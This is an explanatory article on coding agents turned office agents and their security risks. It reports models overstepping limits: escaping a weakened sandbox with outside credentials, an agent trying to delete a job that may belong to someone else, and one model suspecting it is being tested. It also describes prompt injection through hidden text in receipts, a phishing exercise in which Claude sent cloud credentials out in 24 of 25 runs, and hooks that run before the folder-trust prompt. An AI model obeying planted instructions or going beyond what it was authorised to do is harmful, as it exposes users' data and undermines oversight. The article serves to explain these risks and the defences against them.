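# From Coding Agents to Office Agents, and the Security Risks for Companies That Deploy Them

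## From code completion to agents that act on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering. A coding agent does software work and has access to files, a command line and usually the network. An office agent works on documents, email, spreadsheets and business applications for people who do not program. During 2025 and 2026, software companies turned coding agents into office agents, often with little change to the underlying software, because a program that can run commands and edit files can do many tasks besides writing code. The same access lets an agent leak or destroy a company's data, and most office workers cannot understand the commands it runs for them.

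### From suggestions to commands

In June 2021, the code-hosting service GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or functions in the editor as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). It ran on an OpenAI model called Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for a coding agent. This early version of Copilot left every action to the programmer, who accepted or ignored each suggestion, then ran and tested the code by hand. A bad suggestion therefore wasted a few seconds of reading, or introduced a bug if nobody noticed it.

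Cursor, a code editor designed around language models, expanded from working on single lines of code to working on whole projects. Cursor's *Changelog* introduces Composer, an experimental feature that edited several files at once. Cursor's *Copilot++ Chunked Streaming (beta), Composer improvements* (2024), dated 23 July, already lists improvements to Composer, so the feature is at least that old. Later entries in the *Changelog* describe features that did more of the programmer's work. One version added an early agent that chose which files to look at and used the terminal, the window in which a user types commands to the computer. The next version added "Yolo Mode", in which the agent ran terminal commands automatically, and gave the agent the code checker's warnings so that it could fix its own errors. Two versions later, the agent became the default, and a person had to press "continue"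 only after 25 tool calls.

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a terminal-based coding tool called Claude Code as a limited research preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, use command-line tools and send finished code to GitHub. Anthropic said that in its own early testing, the tool completed in one pass tasks that would normally take a person more than 45 minutes. The programmer now only had to state the task, approve steps along the way and judge the result.

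### The agent loop on a folder of receipts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." To see how the loop works, suppose an employee asks an agent to turn a folder of forty receipts, some PDFs and some photographs, into an expense report.

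The model takes in text and images and produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, does everything else, including reading and changing files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's coding agent works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of every available tool, a note on the folder in which the agent is working, and the user's request. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request for the harness to carry out. If it writes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

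For the receipts, the first tool call would probably list the files. The harness runs it and adds forty file names to the prompt. The model then requests the contents of the first receipt, and the harness adds the hotel's name, the date and the amount. After some rounds, the model writes a small program to put the figures into a spreadsheet. The harness runs the program, but it fails because one restaurant wrote the date in an unfamiliar format. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, the model corrects the program, and the second run works. When no further tool call is needed, the model writes a closing message ("The report is in your folder; two receipts have no legible date"), and control returns to the employee.

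Bolin notes that a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness occasionally replaces older material with a shorter version. The employee sees little of this. The security concern is that every receipt the agent opens becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action.

Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, from September 2025, describes an agent's cycle as gathering context, taking action, verifying the work and repeating. Office work differs most from programming in the verification step. Wrong code often fails to run or fails a test, and the failure goes straight back to the model. An expense report that lists a private dinner as client entertainment produces no error message. Anthropic recommends explicit rules where possible, such as a warning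 before an email goes to someone the user has never written to. It also mentions having a second model judge the output, but says this is generally not very robust.

### Why a coding agent is a general one

The receipts task required no software made for expenses. An agent with a command line can reach almost any program on the computer, and where no suitable program exists, it can write one. Anthropic describes this principle as giving the agent a computer. The company learned how broadly it applied from its own staff, who were using Claude Code for research, video creation and note-taking. In the same September 2025 post, it renamed the Claude Code SDK, which outside developers use to build on the harness, to the Claude Agent SDK. Its chat assistant was already writing programs to generate the Excel spreadsheets, PowerPoint presentations and Word documents that users wanted.

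The folder holds only part of what an expense report needs, though. Half of the receipts may be in the employee's mailbox, and the finished report has to go into the accounting system. A connector lets an agent read or act in other services like these. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that handles the login and technical requests, so developers do not have to write a separate integration for each service. The program that an MCP connector links to is called an MCP server.

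The agent may also need to know the company's rules, such as the spending limit for a hotel night in Paris. A finance department could supply them by putting its travel policy into a skill, which Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes as a folder of instructions, scripts and other material. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model picks the tool calls while it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. Pirch and colleagues therefore warn against treating a skill as a fixed procedure. Installing a skill can also put third-party programs on the user's computer.

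Each addition increases what security engineers call the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. According to the paper, better training has steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage only grows as agents gain capabilities and access. An agent that can read only one folder puts that folder at risk. Connecting the mailbox and the accounting system also puts the employee's correspondence and the company's books at risk.

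Engineers limit the damage an agent can do by restricting what it can reach, whatever the model outputs. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, programs and network addresses a process can access. A virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, provides stronger separation from the real computer that hosts it. Anthropic documents isolation options for Claude Code that range from a light sandbox around each command to a full VM. Egress control restricts where data can be sent from a sandbox or VM, for example by listing the only web addresses the agent may contact.

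Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions. An agent in a tight sandbox can therefore still send a message through a mail connector, because the connector operates outside the sandbox. This gap matters more in an office than in a software team, because office agents depend on connectors for much of their usefulness.

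### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose one of the forty receipts comes from a hostile sender and contains, in print too small for a person to notice, a sentence telling any AI system to do something further with the files. The harness appends the receipt's text to the prompt, as it did with the others. The model then receives the employee's request and the sender's in the same stream of text.

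Willison named this attack prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes the weakness to the fact that language models follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. Models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Prompts do carry labels, such as the ranked roles in Codex that indicate how much weight the model should give each message. These labels influence the model's output, but they do not prevent text in a low-ranked message from affecting it.

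The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents, including OpenClaw, an assistant employees install themselves, and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. The security advice in the agents' own instruction files offered little protection in principle, because it is also text for the model, and later text can override it.

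Willison distinguishes prompt injection, which turns an agent against the person using it, from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into saying something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, so a company that confuses the two may dismiss both as the vendor's problem.

The success rate of these attacks keeps changing. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In August 2026 it published a better result, which Willison discusses in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 attacks against newer Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, where software rather than the user approves the agent's actions, and none succeeded.

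That is a real improvement, but it does not prove that the problem is solved. Even if the 720 failed attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, by the usual 95% bound, and they were not independent because they covered only 72 scenarios. Willison wants confirmation from testers whom Anthropic has not hired. He also doubts that any such system could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary set-up steps. He earlier criticised filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying. That criticism still applies to any defence that works by probability.

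### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore a planted instruction, the next best defense is to limit what an attacker gains if the agent obeys it. One test is whether the agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three. The receipts agent acquires them through permissions that look harmless individually.

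| Permission | Why the employee wants it | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts folder | To find the amounts | Private data; untrusted content, since outsiders wrote the receipts |
| Search the mailbox | To find missing receipts | Much more private data; untrusted content from anyone who knows the address |
| Open web pages | To look up exchange rates | Untrusted content; a way out, since a web request can carry data in its address |
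| Send email | To submit the report | A way out |
| Connect to the accounting system | To book the expenses | Private data; a way out if outsiders can see the entries |
| Install a skill from the internet | To apply a ready-made template | Untrusted content, sometimes with programs attached |

With access to only the folder and no network access for its tools, the agent has two of the three elements. A poisoned receipt might still make it write a false report or ruin files in the folder, but the agent could not send those files to the attacker. Permission to open web pages adds the third element. The employee who grants it to look up the Swiss franc exchange rate has no reason to think that the agent could send data out through a currency website.

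A single connector can provide everything needed for data theft. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments from anyone, read private code, and publish proposed changes. In the same 2025 essay, he lists fourteen earlier cases of data theft by prompt injection, demonstrated between April 2023 and February 2025 on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. A vendor cannot do that for tools that a customer has combined.

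Stopping an agent from sending data out is generally the least disruptive remedy, since an agent that cannot read private data or outside documents is not much use in an office. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. Willison approves of it because the restriction follows fixed rules and does not depend on a model's judgement. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that planted instructions can still distort an answer in this mode. The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft, and an agent that passes can still do other harm, such as paying the wrong invoice.

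### When the user is an accountant

The early users of coding agents could, at least in principle, check what the agents did. Anthropic says it could launch Claude Code with requests for approval because its typical user reads the command language, knows which commands delete files, and already installs software from untrusted sources several times a week. Such a user may well click "allow" without looking, but knows enough to refuse. An accountant who sees a command has no basis for allowing or refusing it. Anthropic concludes that where an approval needs expertise that the typical user lacks, administrators should set an absolute boundary that is always on. It applied this to Claude Cowork, an office agent that runs inside a virtual machine.

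The accountant's work is also more exposed. Programmers take in plenty of outside material, but an accounts department spends much of its day opening documents from strangers while also handling bank details and payroll. Its mistakes are also harder to undo. Programmers can usually go back to an earlier version of their code, whereas a payment or an email has already gone to someone else.

The more agents a company runs, the more likely it is that an attack succeeds somewhere. If each of a company's 5,000 office agents received one hostile invoice with a success rate of 0.1%, about five would obey it, and if the attempts were independent, the chance that none did would be below 1%. In practice, agents that run on the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same wording, so most hostile invoices would fail everywhere and a few would work on many agents at once. The company's attack surface,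 meaning the points where an attacker can supply input to its systems or reach something through them, now includes every inbox and shared folder that an agent reads and every connector that an employee has switched on. A connector that runs on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the company has approved it.

A security team would have trouble seeing the damage afterwards. Companies use endpoint detection (EDR) software to monitor what programs do on their computers, but an agent that leaks a file uses access that its user legitimately gave it. Anthropic writes that once a planted instruction has taken effect, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Even that record may be missing when employees use agents that the company has not approved or does not know about, a practice known as shadow use. The security team then cannot decide which permissions the agent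 has, and may not learn about the agent until something has gone wrong.

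## Claude Code: asking the user before each action

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the main safeguard was the user's approval. The agent could read files freely, but it had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for harmless commands, such as one that only prints text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, adds that Claude Code also asked before reading anything outside the folder it started in.

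This safeguard works only if the user reads and understands each request. Anthropic could argue that its users would understand the requests, since most were developers who could tell what a command would do. It had less reason to expect them to read every one. A developer who asks Claude Code to repair a failing test might see a request to run the tests, then one to edit a file, then another to run the tests again. The developer would be right to approve all three, and most of the next fifty. According to Anthropic, users were paying less attention to the requests within weeks.

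### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people read permission requests less carefully as they see more of them. Its telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Neither number proves that users were careless, because most requests concern safe, routine commands, and an attentive developer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users do object when they have something worth reading, although a developer can also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way.

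Anthropic tested how often people approve a request they should refuse. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

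That decline is the best evidence for approval fatigue. The overall level is less certain, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A developer with access to a live customer database might read more carefully.

Many users had also set Claude Code to act without asking them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let it run certain commands without approval, and almost all of those users had a rule broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

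Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking them first. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The experienced group also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking individual steps and intervened when the work went off track. This is a sensible way to supervise a long task, but it depends on noticing the problem in time. Someone watching the screen can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong module but is unlikely to stop an upload that takes half a second.

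### A sandbox around commands

Anthropic first responded in October 2025 by adding an optional sandbox so that Claude Code could ask less often. The sandbox uses security features built into macOS and Linux. Commands inside it can change files only in the project folder, and they can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of approved addresses. The same limits apply to any programs that a command starts. Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, and it asks the user only when a command needs something outside it.

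Anthropic argues that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to servers. Without file limits, it could alter the system files that keep it in the sandbox and so regain network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. An outside company with different projects might see a smaller drop, and the figure does not measure attacks stopped or mistakes avoided. The sandbox probably makes the remaining prompts more useful, because they now mostly concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, but the 84% drop is not evidence that people read them.

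The sandbox also leaves gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, it restricts only commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts set to run automatically at certain moments) still run directly on the user's computer. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a command can run without them if a planted instruction is persuasive enough or a tired user clicks to approve it. Anthropic chose stronger isolation for Claude Cowork.

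Models sometimes bypass a weak boundary even when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

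### Auto mode

A sandbox takes effort to configure, and plenty of ordinary development work needs the network. Developers who were tired of prompts often switched off the checks instead. In March 2026 Anthropic offered them auto mode, in which a second model approves actions in their place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Claude Code can read and search without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests, connector calls and changes to files elsewhere go to the second model, a classifier that allows or blocks them.

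The classifier first runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reasons through whatever the first flagged. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the documents because they may contain planted instructions. A separate filter scans incoming text and adds a warning when something looks like an attack.

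When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic built the classifier mainly to catch what it calls overeager behaviour, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from its internal log, a user asked Claude Code to cancel a job. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

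Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, based on 52 real cases from its staff's sessions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes harm that nobody noticed, because every case came from a session where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

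In two other tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. At the time, Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

By August, Anthropic was instead comparing auto mode with the average user, who had done badly. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the paid study, or 89%. Anthropic's counts imply that 110 commands got past both the testers and auto mode.

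Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he switches from auto mode to checking every step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work is more dangerous.

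Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it again on a set that Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

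On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic extended it to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

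Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, not just developers, with auto mode as the default. Its platform engineering manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people, because he does not want an agent writing to them on his behalf.

### The flaw before the trust prompt

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of these vulnerabilities, the program acted before showing the user an approval request, so the request gave no protection.

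When a developer opens a project for the first time, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. The question is sensible because developers often download a stranger's code just to look at it. A project folder can contain settings for Claude Code, including hooks, and Claude Code read those settings at startup, before it asked the question. An attacker who had written a hook into a shared project could run a program on the developer's computer as soon as the developer opened the folder, before they had a chance to refuse.

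In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying that processing until the user accepts. It advises other developers to treat a local project's settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

The mistake was to let untrusted material influence the program that decides what to trust. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a related restriction that prevents an untrusted project from loosening the checks on itself. Claude Code ignores a project setting that turns on auto mode, and if the project's settings call for skipping all permission checks, the session starts with manual approval instead.

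These fixes ensure that the user's decision takes effect, but they don't protect a user who accepts every folder out of habit, because that user will also accept a malicious one.

### The phishing exercise

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic attacked the company through one of its employees. The employee received an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code and run it. Most of the steps in the prompt were ordinary set-up, but one told Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

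Once someone had pasted this prompt, the model almost never stopped it. The exercise involved only one employee and one prompt, so it does not measure how many employees would fall for such an email.

Most prompt injection reaches an agent through a document or web page, so a defence can compare the agent's actions with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of a report and the agent starts to upload passwords, the action does not fit the request. In the phishing exercise, the upload was part of the employee's request. The employee had not understood it, but a classifier receives only the text, which came from the user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have followed the same script. Some contractors would surely have asked why the set-up involved sending credentials to an outside address, but a company cannot rely on that for its security.

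Limits on file and network access work regardless of who requested an action or how reasonable the request sounded. The agent cannot send credentials from a folder it cannot open, and a transfer fails if the outside address is not on the approved list. Anthropic says the Claude Code sandbox denies network access by default but allows reading, so the network limit would be the main protection here unless the user had also blocked access to the credentials folder. The network limit would not help if the attacker could receive data through an approved address. Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read.

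In August Anthropic described a partial fix for auto mode. The classifier should never approve certain actions, even at the user's request, and one of these is sending secrets to an outside destination. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule no longer depends on intent, but a model still has to recognise that an action would send secrets out.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that several internal agents read Slack. The security team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

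### How often prompt injection succeeds

The model is more likely to resist an attack that comes through a document or web page, and several benchmarks measure how often it does. The attack success rates given earlier for Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark of Gray Swan, a security company.

Those rates had fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for that earlier model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

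Claude models then did so well on Agent Red Teaming that it could hardly tell them apart. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, and 1,130 attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the results from Anthropic's July report on Opus 5:

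| Model | Maker | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. These rates can't be compared directly with the 0.1% for Opus 4.7, because the newer benchmark uses different attacks.

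Newer models seem to have kept or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. It also reports that, in tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This weakness is different from vulnerability to prompt injection, but the phishing exercise showed how an attacker's request can arrive as the user's own. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in the smaller Haiku 5.5 as well. Help Net Security gives the sandbox results for the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2, but no injection rate.

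The success rate of prompt injection can also differ greatly between kinds of work. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Even with them, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time. This matters for office agents, which may have to work through web pages and applications made for people. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 did far better in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. It adds that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

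There is less independent evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests. Gray Swan and the government institutes helped build the new benchmark, but the scores come from Anthropic's own report. Other companies tend to publish less. VentureBeat compared safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic covered four kinds of agent work, OpenAI covered one with a single score, and Google had published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3.

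Trajectory Labs' commissioned test is still the closest thing to an outside test of Claude Code itself. Every attack on Claude models in auto mode failed, while the same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode, which OpenAI has since updated. With all permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode.

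Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it tested. A real attacker can buy access to the current model and keep rewording an attack until it works.

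## Codex: how a coding tool spread to other office jobs

OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, about two months after Anthropic's preview of Claude Code. At first it ran only from the command line and was available only to some users. By July 2026, OpenAI had built the same technology into ChatGPT and was offering it to finance and sales teams. OpenAI has published detailed data on who used Codex. The data show how fast an agent can spread beyond programmers and how few office workers had adopted it by mid-2026, though they should be read with some care because OpenAI sells the product it is measuring.

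### From the command line to ChatGPT

On 2 February 2026, OpenAI launched a Codex desktop app for Macs. It designed the app to be more intuitive than earlier versions, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*. After using a preview copy for a few days, Willison (2026), in *Introducing the Codex app*, highlighted two additions, proper support for skills and "Automations" that run tasks on a schedule. Neither is specific to programming. By early March, more than a million people had downloaded the app and 1.6 million used Codex each week, according to company figures in Fortune (2026).

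On 2 June, OpenAI added six plugins to Codex, each for a different kind of job. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is turning Codex from a coding tool into an enterprise work*, they connected Codex to 62 business applications and included 110 skills. The applications include Salesforce for customer records, Snowflake for company databases and Figma for design. A marketing manager who used to switch between the three could now ask one agent to work across them. The update also introduced Sites, which turns material such as a spreadsheet into an interactive web page that colleagues can use.

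ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent built with Codex technology that breaks a large request into steps and can work for hours. It collects material from email, chat and shared drives and produces documents, spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI says its own finance team used it to find the source data for the month-end accounts, reconcile the figures and prepare the slides, which cut the work from days to hours. On a desktop computer, the agent can also open local files and operate other programs by clicking and typing.

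OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on the same day. In November, it announced that it would move the Work features into ordinary ChatGPT conversations and keep Codex as a separate option, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. Anthropic's Claude Cowork had similarly grown out of people using Claude Code for tasks other than coding.

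### How the researchers counted

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use up to 11 June 2026. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, though three also hold university posts. OpenAI's chief financial officer was among those who reviewed the paper.

The study compares individual users, organizational users and OpenAI's own staff. Individual users have personal accounts, from the free plan to the expensive Pro plan, while organizational users have Business or Enterprise accounts. An employee who does office work on a personal account counts as an individual user, so the organizational figures don't include this shadow use.

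Automated classifiers labelled the requests, and the researchers worked with the totals without reading anyone's messages. They drew a different sample for each question: 3% of users to measure growth among developers and non-developers, 4% of outside users to see what kinds of task people requested, and 0.1% of individual users to estimate how long those tasks were. The last sample included only people who had let OpenAI train models on their data. It excluded organizational accounts, so the study has no estimate of task length for outside companies.

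To separate developers from everyone else, the researchers used a classifier to label each request as software development, other work or personal use, then gave each user their most common label over 30 days. The label describes what people do with Codex, whatever their job, so an accountant who spends a month having it write scripts counts as a developer. When the researchers compared the labels with job titles for a small sample of employees, more than 90% of engineers were classified as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers. Those jobs are easier to classify than that of a product manager who writes specifications and also builds prototypes, and the researchers report no accuracy figure for mixed jobs like that.

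To estimate task length, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the text of a conversation and asked how many minutes of hands-on work the task would take an experienced person without AI. The share of sampled users who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

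The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its time estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average of the five fastest human times, so it can roughly tell a short programming problem from a long one. They did not test whether it can judge how long a contract review takes. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), advises treating the thresholds as approximate.

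A user needed only one long request in a month to count toward the 70.2%, even if the agent did not complete it. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* said these users made requests estimated to save more than an hour of human work, but the researchers did not measure time saved.

### A sixth of the users, most of the tokens

| Measure, June 2026 | Individual accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
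|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Growth in non-developers since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |
| Codex users who used a skill in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once in the past week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

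At outside organizations, 17.3% of the people who had recently used ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex, but it generated 63.3% of the two products' output tokens.

The two figures differ mainly because an agent writes far more than a chatbot for each task. An employee who asks ChatGPT how to lay out an expense report gets perhaps a page of text. An agent that prepares the report writes dozens of tool calls and a whole program, all of which count as output. People who adopt Codex also tend to be heavy users of AI. The published shares imply that the average organizational Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens through Codex as the average active user did through ChatGPT. For individual accounts, the ratio was about twenty or more.

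The same thing happens within a profession. Codex generated 17.6% of all tokens for legal staff at outside organizations, but only 1.9% for the average legal user. Suppose a company has 50 lawyers. Forty-nine generate 1,000 tokens each in ChatGPT, and one generates 10,500 in Codex. Codex then accounts for about 18% of the department's tokens, but the lawyers' individual Codex shares average only 2%, because 49 of them are zero. For engineers, the published figures were 88.3% of all tokens and 26.8% for the average user.

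A security team needs both measures, because the share of people using agents roughly shows how many employees' files and accounts agents can reach, and the token share indicates how much the agents do there. Agents could produce 63% of a company's AI output with only about one in six employees using them, so a manager who hears only the first figure might think most of the staff use them.

Some Codex use is also plain conversation. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, where a turn is one request and the response to it. The study counts ChatGPT turns as chatbot use, though 21.9% of them also used an external tool.

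### Where the 137-fold growth started

OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through individual accounts grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The multiple is large partly because very few non-developers used Codex at the start. Axios puts the share of active users at outside organizations who used Codex in August 2025 at just above 0%. Growth among OpenAI's own staff, who started from a much higher level, was only 12-fold.

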